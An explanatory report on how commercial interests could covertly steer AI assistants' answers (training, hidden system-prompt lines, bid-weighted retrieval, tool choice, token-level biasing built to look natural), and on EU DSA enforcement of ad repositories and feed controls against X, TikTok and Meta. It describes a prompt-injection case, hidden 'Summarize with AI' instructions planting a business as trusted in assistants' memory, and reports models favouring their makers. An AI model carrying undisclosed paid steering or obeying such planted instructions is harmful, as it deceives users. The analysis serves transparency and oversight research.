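# Auditing Commercial Influence in AI Assistants: Lessons from Platform Ad Transparency Rules

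## How commercial interests can enter an assistant's answer, and what platforms must disclose

An AI assistant is a conversational service, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions with text generated by a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Several of the largest assistants now carry advertising. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' documentation as of May 2026 and found paid ads on ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results. The ads are fairly conventional, appearing in labelled boxes separate from the generated text.

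Whether commercial interests also affect the text itself is a separate, harder question. Regulators have faced a similar one with social networks and search engines, which have long mixed paid and unpaid content and ranked both by methods that outsiders cannot inspect. The European Union responded with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets transparency and risk duties for online services.

A sponsored unit is a labelled advertisement that appears beside or below an assistant's answer, separate from its text, so the user can recognise it as an ad and skip it. One of the mock-ups in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) shows a general answer about travelling to Santa Fe with a labelled listing for desert cottages called Pueblo & Pine. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads by matching advertisers' submissions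 to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads, and the ads do not affect the answer.

The cottages could instead appear in the answer itself, where the third sentence recommends them, without a label, as a quiet base for the weekend. They may well be the best choice, but their owner may also have paid for the sentence, and the user couldn't tell from the wording. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises this worry about hotel chains and airlines. An assistant may recommend one because it is best for the traveller, or because a company collects a fee for each mention. The worry is greater when an answer reads like personal advice, as ChatGPT's often do. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to several systems and found a first-person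 preference ("my pick") in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini.

Commercial steering is a change in an assistant's answer that serves a commercial interest, compared with the answer the assistant would have given without that interest.

### Where money can act on an answer

Commercial interests can first enter an assistant's answers during training. A model picks up associations with brands from the text it learns from, and nobody has to pay for that. In the experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), established brands received nearly every recommendation when the competing products were otherwise identical. This advantage disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality, and the products' attributes then accounted for 82% of the variance.

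A developer can also deliberately train a model to serve commercial interests. In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 58,999 answers with ads written into them, for training models to write such answers. Training is poorly suited to ordinary campaigns, though. Advertisers come and go, and each change in the catalogue means training again, as Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdSteer*. Training would better suit an interest that stays the same for years, such as the developer's own product line.

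Before the user's question, the model reads the system prompt (hidden instructions from the operator) and often notes that the assistant saved from earlier conversations. Qiu and Mei observe that anyone who can write into this material can shape every answer that follows. One added line ("when users ask about Santa Fe, mention Pueblo & Pine") could promote a business, and the operator could delete it an hour later, with nothing for the user to inspect at any point. The method is crude, and Lin and colleagues note that models given sponsored content this way often drop or alter the brand name because nothing controls the wording.

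For a hotel request, the assistant will probably also run a search. In this step, called retrieval, it fetches web pages, product listings or documents to base its answer on, normally by scoring candidates for relevance and keeping the top few. Qiu and Mei describe how payment could enter here. The operator adds an advertiser's bid to the relevance score, and the cottages' own website outranks an independent review. The model then summarises its sources faithfully, but the selection of sources already favours the advertiser. Detecting this would require access to the index or the ranking scores, which outside auditors usually lack.

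Contracts also matter at this step because they determine which sources an assistant can find. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point to agreements that give both OpenAI and Google real-time access to Reddit, and to OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which makes Politico and Business Insider available to ChatGPT.

Assistants increasingly work through tools, which are outside services the model can call, and a small preference for one tool can have large effects. If the model sends a hotel request to Expedia, every hotel listed only on Booking.com is excluded before any comparison begins. Qiu and Mei call this total foreclosure. By contrast, a search engine that favours its own services still lists its rivals further down the page. Qiu and Mei write the chance that a hotel is recommended as a sum over all the tools the model might choose and all the options each tool might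 return. Every term includes the probability of choosing that tool, so a tool with probability zero contributes nothing to the sum, however good its hotels are.

An assistant's choice of tool seems easy to shift, at least with 2025 models. Models choose among tools based on their written descriptions, and *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times more, even though the tool itself was unchanged. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found, using a benchmark, that models favoured some tools over equivalent ones.

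In the last step, the model writes the answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. AdSteer, the method of Lin and colleagues, changes those probabilities directly by adding a bias *b* to the scores of the tokens that continue a sponsored name, which multiplies their odds by e to the power *b*. For example, a bias of 2 raises a token's chance of coming next from 10% to about 45%.

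The system starts steering only after the model has produced the first tokens of a sponsored name on its own, and it stops once the name is complete. A small trained module sets the strength of the steering. Training rewards the module for completed brand mentions and penalizes it for straying from the unsteered probabilities, which favours ads that leave the text close to what the model would have written anyway. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the ads harder to spot by their style. An operator can also let the model finish its answer and then use a second pass to rewrite it around an ad, which takes extra computation.

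These techniques exist, and several are inexpensive, but this is not evidence that any deployed assistant uses them. NaiAD and AdSteer are research work, and Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented production system that auctions places inside generated text.

### Steering as a difference between two probabilities

Qiu and Mei take their definition from causal statistics. Let *x* be a product, say the cottages; *u* the user's preferences; *c* the context, here the request for a hotel; and π an intervention at any of the steps above. The effect of the intervention is then

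ATE(π; u, c) = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

The average treatment effect (ATE), a term also used in medical trials, is the probability that the assistant recommends the cottages to this user in this conversation with the intervention, minus the probability without it. If the assistant recommends the cottages in 180 of 1,000 answers when the retrieval score includes a bid, and in 120 of 1,000 when it does not, the effect is 0.06, or six percentage points.

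The *do* means setting something rather than just observing it. The definition compares what happens to the same hotel with the intervention on and off, keeping everything else the same. This matters because hotel chains that advertise heavily probably also get recommended often because they are large and the web has a lot of text about them, so advertising and recommendations would be correlated even without steering.

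A practical reason to compare probabilities instead of two single answers is that answers vary even when the question stays the same. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of their questions three times. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, some repeats called a product "the best" and others did not. If one answer mentions the cottages and another doesn't, that difference alone is therefore not evidence of commercial influence.

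The baseline, the second term in the formula, describes the assistant without the intervention, and that assistant may itself be biased. If the training text already tilts a model towards famous chains, as *Incumbent Advantage* suggests for near-identical products, the tilt belongs to the baseline and counts as zero steering. The definition excludes this bias, even if it is large, because bias that nobody intervened to cause is a separate problem. A definition based on fairness would first require everyone to agree on which hotel in Santa Fe is fairest to recommend.

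The effect of a commercial interest is harder to measure when it was introduced during training. An operator can test a line in a system prompt by deleting it and running the question again. To make the same comparison for a trained-in preference, the operator would need a version of the model that never had that training, and may not have one. Qiu and Mei list robust neutral baselines as an open problem, and say that their framework supplies a vocabulary but does not prove that the effect can be recovered from data.

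### Four tiers of influence

An assistant can be steered to sell a product without naming it. Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers by how far the thing they change is from the visible text.

Tier 1 is the product mention. In the example so far, an intervention put the cottages in the answer, where a reader can at least see their name.

Tier 2 is framing. The intervention shifts which category or storyline an answer favours, and the product benefits at one remove. In one of Qiu and Mei's examples, a dominant treadmill maker pays for the advice that the user should invest in a good treadmill. In another, supplement makers pay for answers about tiredness that dwell on vitamin deficiency rather than on changes in lifestyle. Writing *X* for the framing,

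P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c), summed over all framings X

A product's overall chance of appearing in an answer is the chance of each framing multiplied by the product's chance within that framing, added up across all framings. Suppose half the answers about Santa Fe discuss desert retreats and half discuss hotels in the old town, and a group of cottages appears in 40% of the desert answers and none of the others. The cottages' overall chance is 20%. If the share of desert answers rises to 80%, that chance rises to 32%, with no change to how the assistant ranks individual places. Every sentence in those answers may be true, and no particular phrase could be labelled "sponsored".

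Tier 3, behavioural redirection, changes which link the assistant suggests, which follow-up question it offers, or which booking service it calls. For example, after the hotel answer, the assistant might offer to check availability through one particular site. Perplexity, an AI search company, sold sponsored follow-up questions for a while and has reportedly phased them out. Qiu and Mei count this among the few deployed examples. This tier is hard to judge because the same suggestion can also be convenient for the user.

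Tier 4 is preference shaping, which works on the user over many conversations. An assistant that keeps praising one hotel chain's reliability, or has the chain stored in its memory as a favourite, may lead a traveller to ask for that chain by name. The formula for a single answer then returns roughly zero, because an unsteered assistant would also recommend the chain the traveller now wants. Detecting the effect requires comparing this traveller with a similar one who never had the earlier conversations. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of this kind of commercial steering in deployed products. They rely on studies in which conversations with models shifted political attitudes or weakened conspiracy beliefs, which make the tier plausible but don't show that anyone sells it.

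### Who does the steering

Three kinds of interest can lie behind an intervention. In paid advertising, an outside party pays the platform. In self-preferencing, the platform favours its own products without outside payment. In third-party manipulation, an outsider exploits prompts, web pages or product descriptions without the platform's cooperation. The resulting answers may look identical, but Qiu and Mei distinguish the three because their remedies differ: disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for self-preferencing, and platform security for third-party manipulation.

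Some models show self-preferencing in tests, leaning towards the companies that built them, though possibly nobody decided they should. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how far models play down controversies about their makers. Among the models tested, xAI's Grok 4.20 had a partiality score of 0.183. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.031, which is small but distinguishable from zero, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear effect.

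In 20 of 24 tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave higher ratings to whichever candidate or piece of software matched their supposed identity, and the effect varied with the identity the researchers assigned. An ordinary line in a system prompt telling the model who made it may therefore be enough to bias a comparison between the maker's product and a rival's. It is debatable whether this by-product counts as an intervention, though the formula does not include intent.

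Third parties are already manipulating AI assistants. Microsoft's security researchers found ordinary businesses hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the business as a trusted source. These instructions can reach assistants that carry no advertising, so a promise to stay ad-free does not prevent this manipulation.

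Licensing deals don't fit neatly into any of the three. Nobody in OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer pays to have a hotel recommended, but the assistant may mention a hotel because Business Insider, which Axel Springer owns, has reviewed it.

### The disclosure duties in the Digital Services Act

Two of the DSA's rules apply to online platforms generally. Under Article 26, in the text from the Council of the European Union, a platform must label each ad as an ad when the user sees it, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give the main criteria it used to choose who sees the ad. Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects or orders what a user sees. Platforms must explain these systems' main parameters in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them.

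The other four apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated for the strictest duties. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent compliance audit at least once a year. Each audit ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires those that use recommender systems to offer at least one version of each system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

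Article 39 requires a service to keep an ad repository, a public, searchable archive of the ads it has shown. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA* lists the required fields, which include each ad's content, advertiser, payer, dates, targeting criteria and reach. Each entry must stay available until a year after the ad last ran. Article 40 provides access to data that the public cannot see. Regulators can demand what they need to check compliance, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain data to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection.

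The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

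## Tests of ad repositories: are the ads there, and can they be found?

ChatGPT carries ads, so its designation means it will need an ad repository. The first services designated as very large have had to run one since August 2023, and outside testers have yet to find one that fully works. Some ads are missing, and people can find others only if they already know who placed them.

### The entries Article 39 requires

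Article 39 requires ad repositories to include each ad's content, advertiser, payer, dates, targeting and reach. Under the text that Hannes Snellman reproduces, the content must include the name of the product, service or brand and the subject matter. The targeting entry must give the main parameters for excluding people as well as for including them, and the reach entry must include totals by EU country for the groups the advertiser targeted.

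A service must keep each entry for a year after the ad last ran and let the public search by several criteria at once. It must also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' software request the data. The repository must not contain personal data about the people who saw the ads.

One exception is important for scams. When a service removes an ad because it seems illegal or breaks the service's terms, the repository must delete the ad's content, advertiser and payer, and give details of the removal instead. This keeps illegal material out of a public archive, but it also prevents people from looking up the removed ad by brand or advertiser.

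Facebook and Google built ad archives before the law required them, with records going back to 2018. In 2019, under an EU code of practice on disinformation, they let researchers search the archives through APIs. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024) reports that Facebook's early API did not show whom advertisers were targeting, limited the number of searches, and gave ads no unique identifier, so Mozilla could not even estimate how many ads were missing. Google's was easier to use but also lacked targeting data. By 2024, both companies had added this data, and eleven of the largest technology companies ran ad repositories.

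### Looking up ads from live feeds

Testers cannot tell which ads are missing from a repository by searching the repository alone, so they start on the platform. They record the ads that appear in a live feed, search the repository for each one, and calculate the share they find.

That share depends on both whether the repository contains the ads and whether its search returns them. If a repository lists 90% of ads and its search returns 80% of the listed ones, testers will find 72%, and they can't easily tell how much of the shortfall comes from unlisted ads and how much from failed searches.

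Mozilla and CheckFirst, a research company, tested platforms' ad repositories between December 2023 and January 2024. The testers captured 100 ads at random on each platform, waited 24 hours, and searched for the same ads in the platform's ad repository by keyword or advertiser. They found all of them on X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube, 99% on AliExpress, 87% on Pinterest, 83% on TikTok and Instagram, about 75% on Bing, 67% on Google Search and 65% on Facebook.

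With 100 ads per platform, a result of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the order of the last three platforms means little. Even a repository with a perfect score could be missing up to 3% of the platform's ads.

Mozilla offers two possible reasons why the results for YouTube and Google Search differ even though they share one repository. Some search ads may take two or three days to appear there. Others are "responsive" ads, which Google assembles from interchangeable texts, images and links, so the version a tester saw may not match any single entry. Testers struggled to match any of their ads on Booking.com because the entries looked so alike, and they could not run the test on Zalando. An assistant that reworded its ads to suit each conversation would be even harder to check this way, since two users might never see the same wording.

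### The decision against X

X did not repeat its perfect score in a later study by Paul Bouchaud of ISC-PIF, a complex systems institute in Paris. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found X in breach of Article 39, draws on that study. Bouchaud had a record of 31,362 ads that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024. The repository returned 58% of 250 ads drawn at random from that record.

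Bouchaud also checked 12,175 ads from 20 of the country's 200 largest advertisers on X. One advertiser didn't appear in the search results at all. Excluding its ads, the repository returned 5,768 of 11,045, or 52%. Counting them as missing, which seems fairer, lowers the share to 47%.

The ads missing from Bouchaud's search were probably in the repository at first and disappeared later, which would reconcile Bouchaud's findings with Mozilla's. Mozilla searched one day after seeing each ad. Many of Bouchaud's ads were months old, and Bouchaud attributes the gaps largely to advertisers who had deleted their accounts or whose accounts X had suspended. According to the Commission, Mozilla checked only ten ads on X, all shown to one user, although Mozilla gives the number as 100 for each platform. Even with ten ads, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the repository had held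 a random 58% of ads on the day after they ran, the probability of finding all ten would have been about 0.4%.

The European Commission observed this in 2024. On 7 May, a search for one large advertiser in Germany returned more than 260 ads. On 13 June, a search covering the same period returned none, though some of the ads were less than a year old. The one-year rule exists partly to stop dishonest advertisers from erasing their record by deleting their ads.

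X's repository was also very hard to search. Users had to specify one advertiser, one EU country and one period for every search. They could not search for every ad about a product or every ad aimed at a certain group. The results came as a spreadsheet with a link in place of each ad's content, and the link was useless once the advertiser had deleted or changed the post.

Every search of X's ad repository took three minutes and twenty seconds, even when the result was empty. While a user waits, the browser sends X a request every two seconds to check whether the report is ready, and the Commission found that the tool produced the report only at the hundredth request. When the Commission sent the hundred requests in quick succession, the same report arrived within seconds. At the normal speed, looking up one advertiser in all 27 EU countries took an hour and a half, and looking up 200 advertisers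 one after another would take more than twelve days. X denied slowing the tool on purpose and blamed its technical architecture.

X's API should have spared researchers these difficulties, but it returned an error in the Commission's repeated trials, even with a $100-a-month subscription. X called the error a bug and said it had fixed it in July 2024. The API failed again in February 2025.

X replied that the Commission had never issued the repository guidelines that Article 39 allows it to issue. It also pointed out that its independent auditor under Article 37 had passed the repository, though that auditor could not get the API to work. The complaint about guidelines has some force for vague terms such as "multicriteria queries", which Article 39 does not define and the Commission reads as covering nearly every required field. But X did not need guidelines to know that a built-in delay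 makes a tool harder to use, or that entries should not disappear after a month.

The decision also covers Article 40(12), which gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. The European Commission objected to X's narrow view of who qualified, its small data quotas and its ban on scraping, the automated collection of public pages. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes X's procedures for granting access as fraught with obstacles. Testing an ad repository properly requires a large, independent record of what users saw, which is harder to build when a platform bans scraping.

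The Commission fined X €120 million for these two breaches and for its paid blue checkmarks, which it considered deceptive. This was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026).

Repairs have been slow. On 16 July 2026, more than seven months after the decision, the European Commission announced that it had accepted X's action plan (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Under the plan, X will improve the repository's search, shorten the response time, publish more about each ad and provide a working API. It will also give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to scrape it.

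The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points. X has until January 2027 to make the changes, and an external audit will follow. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the case, and ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X.

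### Four more repositories in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), from the AdWatch project of the Austrian research institute ÖIAT. It rates the repositories of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat on 13 criteria taken from Article 39, using a four-step scale from "yes" to "no". The criteria cover access, search and the information in each entry. The researchers also searched the repositories for ads from the platforms' feeds, as Mozilla had done. As of April 2026, none of the four fully complied, though Meta came closest and Snapchat was furthest away.

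| | Meta | TikTok | Google | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Free text or advertiser | Free text or advertiser, but obvious terms often fail | Advertiser name or web address only | Advertiser's exact username only |
| Ad content | Complete | Video only, without description, hashtags or link | Complete | Link sometimes missing |
| Targeting | Age, gender, location | Age, gender, country and sometimes interests or past behaviour | Broad categories only | Age and gender |
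| Reach | Exact figures by location, gender and age | Wide ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 | Wide ranges, one country at a time | Exact figures |

Google fills in the targeting field in its ad repository, but the entry reveals almost nothing. A user can see that an advertiser selected people by "demographic characteristics", but not whether that meant age or gender. To find an ad's reach across the EU, the user must run 27 separate queries and add up vague ranges.

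The feed test went worst on Snapchat, where ÖIAT could not find most of the ads it had seen. Two years earlier, Mozilla had found all 100 ads it looked for. ÖIAT gives no counts, and the two teams may have searched differently, so it is hard to say how much Snapchat's repository deteriorated. Snapchat substantially improved the repository in April 2026, during ÖIAT's assessment. The results of a single test evidently go out of date quickly.

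Meta's search was among the more stable, but ads that ÖIAT had found earlier sometimes disappeared, and searching for phrases copied from an ad's text did not always return the ad.

All four repositories have fields for the advertiser and the payer, but advertisers fill these in themselves and can enter anything. Google and Meta offer to verify advertisers' identities with official documents and say they will gradually make this mandatory, but many advertisers still run ads without it. TikTok and Snapchat have no verification meant for advertisers. For many ads, the accuracy of the payer field therefore depends on the payer's honesty, and scammers have an incentive to lie.

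The Commission provisionally found TikTok's repository in breach in May 2025. On 5 December 2025, the day of its decision against X, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok, which avoid a fine and a long dispute. TikTok promised to show the full content of each ad, including its web links, to add new information within 24 hours, to disclose targeting along with the age and gender of the people reached, and to improve search and filters. The deadlines range from two to twelve months. When ÖIAT checked in April 2026, four months in, the earliest deadlines should have passed, but TikTok had carried out none of these commitments.

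A more serious allegation is that Meta deliberately removed fraudulent ads from its repository to make scams look rarer to outside auditors. ÖIAT cites a December 2025 Reuters investigation, based on internal Meta documents, as an indication of this. Regulators want scam ads removed, but if a company concentrates on the ads that an auditor is likely to find and leaves others running, an auditor who relies on the repository will underestimate how many scam ads remain on the platform. Ads that users had already recorded in their own feeds would give a more accurate picture, because Meta cannot edit those recordings afterwards. As of April 2026, the Commission had not found Meta in breach of Article 39.

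### Attempts to avoid the duty

Some companies have tried to avoid publishing a repository at all. *Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026), a student working paper from Stanford Law School, covers three cases in which companies asked the EU courts to suspend Article 39 while their main lawsuits continued.

Amazon argued that a repository would expose its advertising strategies to competitors and drive sellers away. It won a temporary exemption, so Mozilla could not include Amazon in its test. Amazon lost the exemption in March 2024. The Court of Justice noted that advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and that the company's expert had listed possible harms without showing that they were likely.

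Aylo, which runs Pornhub, said that anti-pornography groups would use the repository to identify and harass its advertisers. The court refused to consider this because Aylo had raised it too late. WebGroup, the company behind XVideos, made the same argument in time and said that advertising was its only source of income. It also lost, because the judges could weigh only the harm to WebGroup itself, and the company had not shown that it risked going out of business. The court added that if some advertisers moved to smaller services without a repository, this would be consistent with the DSA's aim of placing stricter duties on the largest services.

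Prescott suggests that advertisers could also sue in their own name, citing a 2022 ruling in which the Court of Justice struck down public access to a register of company owners because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Prescott expects any relief on this ground to be limited to advertisers who face a real risk of abuse. A platform could also move its advertising into a separate company with too few users for the rules to apply, but Prescott doubts that a court would allow this, since every platform would then do the same.

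The three rulings concerned only temporary suspension, so they do not settle whether Article 39 is compatible with fundamental rights. Still, a service that carries ads would be unwise to plan on an exemption. Future disputes will probably be about the quality of repositories, as in the case against X.

### What a complete repository would still miss

Despite their faults, repositories have made some research much easier. Platforms show each ad to a selected audience, so journalists outside that audience may never see it unless they can search an archive. Before the 2024 European elections, the research group AI Forensics analysed disinformation campaigns, probably of Russian origin, in ads on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission used this study to show that X's repository prevented such research, because a researcher would have needed the advertisers' names in advance to find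 a similar campaign there.

Researchers need data from users to answer some questions, even when the repository works. Because Article 39 rightly keeps recipients' personal data out, a repository can't show which ads reached the same person. Ad impressions donated by users, usually through a browser extension, can show this. A team in Australia has collected 435,000 of them from 891 Facebook users. The team can use them to study whether people in poorer areas see more gambling ads, and whether the same person sees them repeatedly. A repository's totals by country, or even by age and gender, would not reveal this. Donated data, however, contain only what the donors happened to see.

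Neither kind of data covers unlabelled paid content well. Under Article 39, a repository must also include commercial posts by users, such as an influencer's recommendation of a face cream, but only if the user has declared them as commercial. Mozilla cites an investigation by the Commission and consumer authorities in which 97% of influencers published commercial content and only 20% consistently disclosed it. Meta, TikTok and Snapchat have sections for declared posts, but ÖIAT calls these sections practically unusable. Google has no such section. X's version was a 13-gigabyte file in which every entry appeared at least 57 times.

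A repository could therefore list every ad that the platform recognises as an ad and still omit most of its paid recommendations. In an AI assistant, commercial steering would occur through these unlisted recommendations. If the cottages in Santa Fe appear in a labelled box beside the answer, they belong in the repository, but if their owner has paid for a favourable sentence inside the answer and the operator does not treat it as an ad, the repository will have no entry for it.

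ÖIAT recommends regular, independent comparisons between the ads that users see and those in the repository. Such comparisons would be a good test of an assistant's sponsored units, provided the sample came from users and not from the operator. They could not detect steering in the assistant's text, because a user who records an unlabelled sentence cannot know whether it was paid for.

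## Evidence on recommender disclosure and feeds without profiling

An ad repository covers only what a platform recognises as an ad. For the rest of the feed, the DSA relies on platforms explaining how their recommender systems work and offering a feed without profiling. So far, the requirement to offer that feed has been easier to enforce than the requirement to explain.

### What Articles 27 and 38 require

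Article 27, as reproduced by Prighter, requires a platform's terms and conditions to set out the main parameters that explain why its recommender system suggests certain information. At a minimum, the platform must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance. It doesn't have to publish numerical weights or explain individual recommendations.

The terms need only describe "any options" users have, so a platform that offers none has none to describe. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking happens.

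Article 38 closes this gap for very large services by requiring them to offer a version of their recommender systems without profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues in a complaint against YouTube that the rule on easy access also covers this version, because Article 38 applies "in addition to" Article 27. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) reads Article 38 as extending to advertising, since recommender systems also select ads. On that reading, users of very large services can refuse ads based on profiling.

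Payment can still influence the ranking when a user refuses profiling. A feed that shows everyone the highest bidder first uses no profile of the user, just like a feed sorted by date. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon argued that Article 38 prevented it from offering customers the most relevant products. The EU's General Court rejected this argument, partly because Article 38 does not limit how a platform presents products in the version without profiling. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about commercial steering, because nothing in Article 38 itself would stop a shop from putting its own brand first in that version.

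### What TikTok's list tells a user

In 2020, TikTok published an explanation of how it chooses videos for its For You feed, the stream on the app's home screen. The factors it lists include a user's interactions, such as liking a video or watching it to the end; information about the video, such as captions, sounds and hashtags; and device and account settings, such as language and country. TikTok says that finishing a longer video counts for more than living in the same country as its creator.

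Suppose a user sees a video praising cottages in Santa Fe. She can infer from the list of ranking factors that her viewing history probably mattered more than her phone's language setting, but she can't tell which of the videos she watched led to this one, or whether she would have seen it anyway.

Knowing the factors' order of importance isn't enough to predict which video will rank higher. A system much simpler than TikTok's might multiply the chance that a user will finish a video by some weight, then add one point if the creator lives in her country. Suppose video A has a 60% chance and a foreign creator, and video B has a 40% chance and a local one. If the weight is 10, A wins by 6 points to 5. If the weight is 3, B wins by 2.2 to 1.8. TikTok's statement would be true in both cases, because finishing a video still counts for more than the creator's country.

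The list may also be accurate but incomplete. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, note that terms such as "most significant" remain undefined, so platforms and their auditors develop their own interpretations. A payment that changed one recommendation in fifty might not count as a main parameter.

TikTok's statements about what it does not use are more informative. It says that neither an account's follower count nor its record of popular videos is a direct factor in recommendations. The word "direct" allows for indirect effects, but a tester could at least look for evidence against the claim. OpenAI makes the same kind of claim when it says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

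### Tests with cloned accounts

For a time, TikTok also gave reasons for showing individual videos. Solarova and colleagues cite an audit in which the reason "You commented on similar videos" appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. These explanations were wrong, but they were specific enough for the auditors to discover the error. The feature had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

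General lists are harder to disprove, so researchers test whether the listed signals have roughly the expected effects, usually with accounts they run themselves to imitate a type of user. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments of this kind after three years and found that the results had changed significantly. Watching now had the strongest effect on the feed, and the effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. This fits TikTok's list reasonably well.

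The results for likes and follows are less reliable. The team later found, from data obtained under EU privacy law, that TikTok's system may have ignored these actions in some of the tests. If so, those tests are weak evidence of what a real user's like would do. Repeating the experiments took about nine person-months, which is a lot for findings that may not last.

The most careful test of TikTok's controls is *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026). They cloned accounts so they could compare ones with identical histories. To do this, they recorded the data the app sent while one account watched videos, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it to TikTok's servers. The new account then had the same viewing history without having watched anything. In a check with four clones, each received about as many cooking videos as the original,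 and far more than accounts with no history.

The team then had clones of a cooking fan behave in different ways. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them and 16% for clones that skipped every one. For clones that pressed "Not interested" after each cooking video, the share fell to 4.75%, which was not statistically different from the share for an account without the history. The button works well, but users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

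Across 15 runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button worked clearly better than skipping in ten. The effect of skipping often wore off. In 11 of the 15 runs, clones that went back to watching the topic soon saw significantly more of it than clones that kept skipping. Some of this is what a recommender system should do, since the accounts were watching again, but it is less welcome for someone trying to avoid betting who gives in once.

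Kaplan and colleagues' method comes close to the definition of steering as a difference between two probabilities. They kept the history the same, changed one input, and compared what followed. But they could change only what a user can change, and nobody outside TikTok can clone an account and then switch off an advertiser's payment.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The best evidence on feed choice comes from the Netherlands. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and each app returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened it. In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam, using a procedure for urgent cases, with a national election due in late October.

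On 2 October 2025, the District Court found that the option of a feed without profiling was not directly and easily accessible in several parts of the apps, although Meta's own auditors had concluded in 2024 that it was. The apps also reset the user's choice automatically, and having to choose again at every visit tires people out until they stop choosing. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta...*, explains that the court treated this reset as a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 prohibits.

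Meta had argued that moving between sections of the app could count as a new choice. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the judges found this implausible, because a user who has deliberately turned profiling off does not ask for it again by opening another section. They ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice across sections and visits, and to make the option easy to reach. If Meta did not comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

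Meta said the work would take six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of 2025, so the feeds did not change in time for the election that had made the ruling urgent. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, six days late and about three months after the ruling. It kept around 4% of users on the old design until at least mid-March, saying it needed to find bugs.

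In the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the DSA, so the appeal was mainly about urgency and deadlines. The court upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The court also ruled against Bits of Freedom on a smaller point, because it thought a "v" symbol beside the words "For You" was a clear enough sign of a menu.

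A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the company was confident it complied with the DSA and would challenge the ruling in full proceedings. By May, Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, and the European Commission has not issued an official interpretation of the rule on easy access. Fabbri suggests that a final win for Bits of Freedom could set a precedent for the rest of the EU.

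Checking whether Meta had obeyed the order was hard, even for something as visible as a menu. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") describes months of testing with help from users and technical experts. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so a wrong menu could be an experiment, a bug or a failure to carry out the order. By August, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta seemed to be complying, but it still disputed whether Meta had done so on time.

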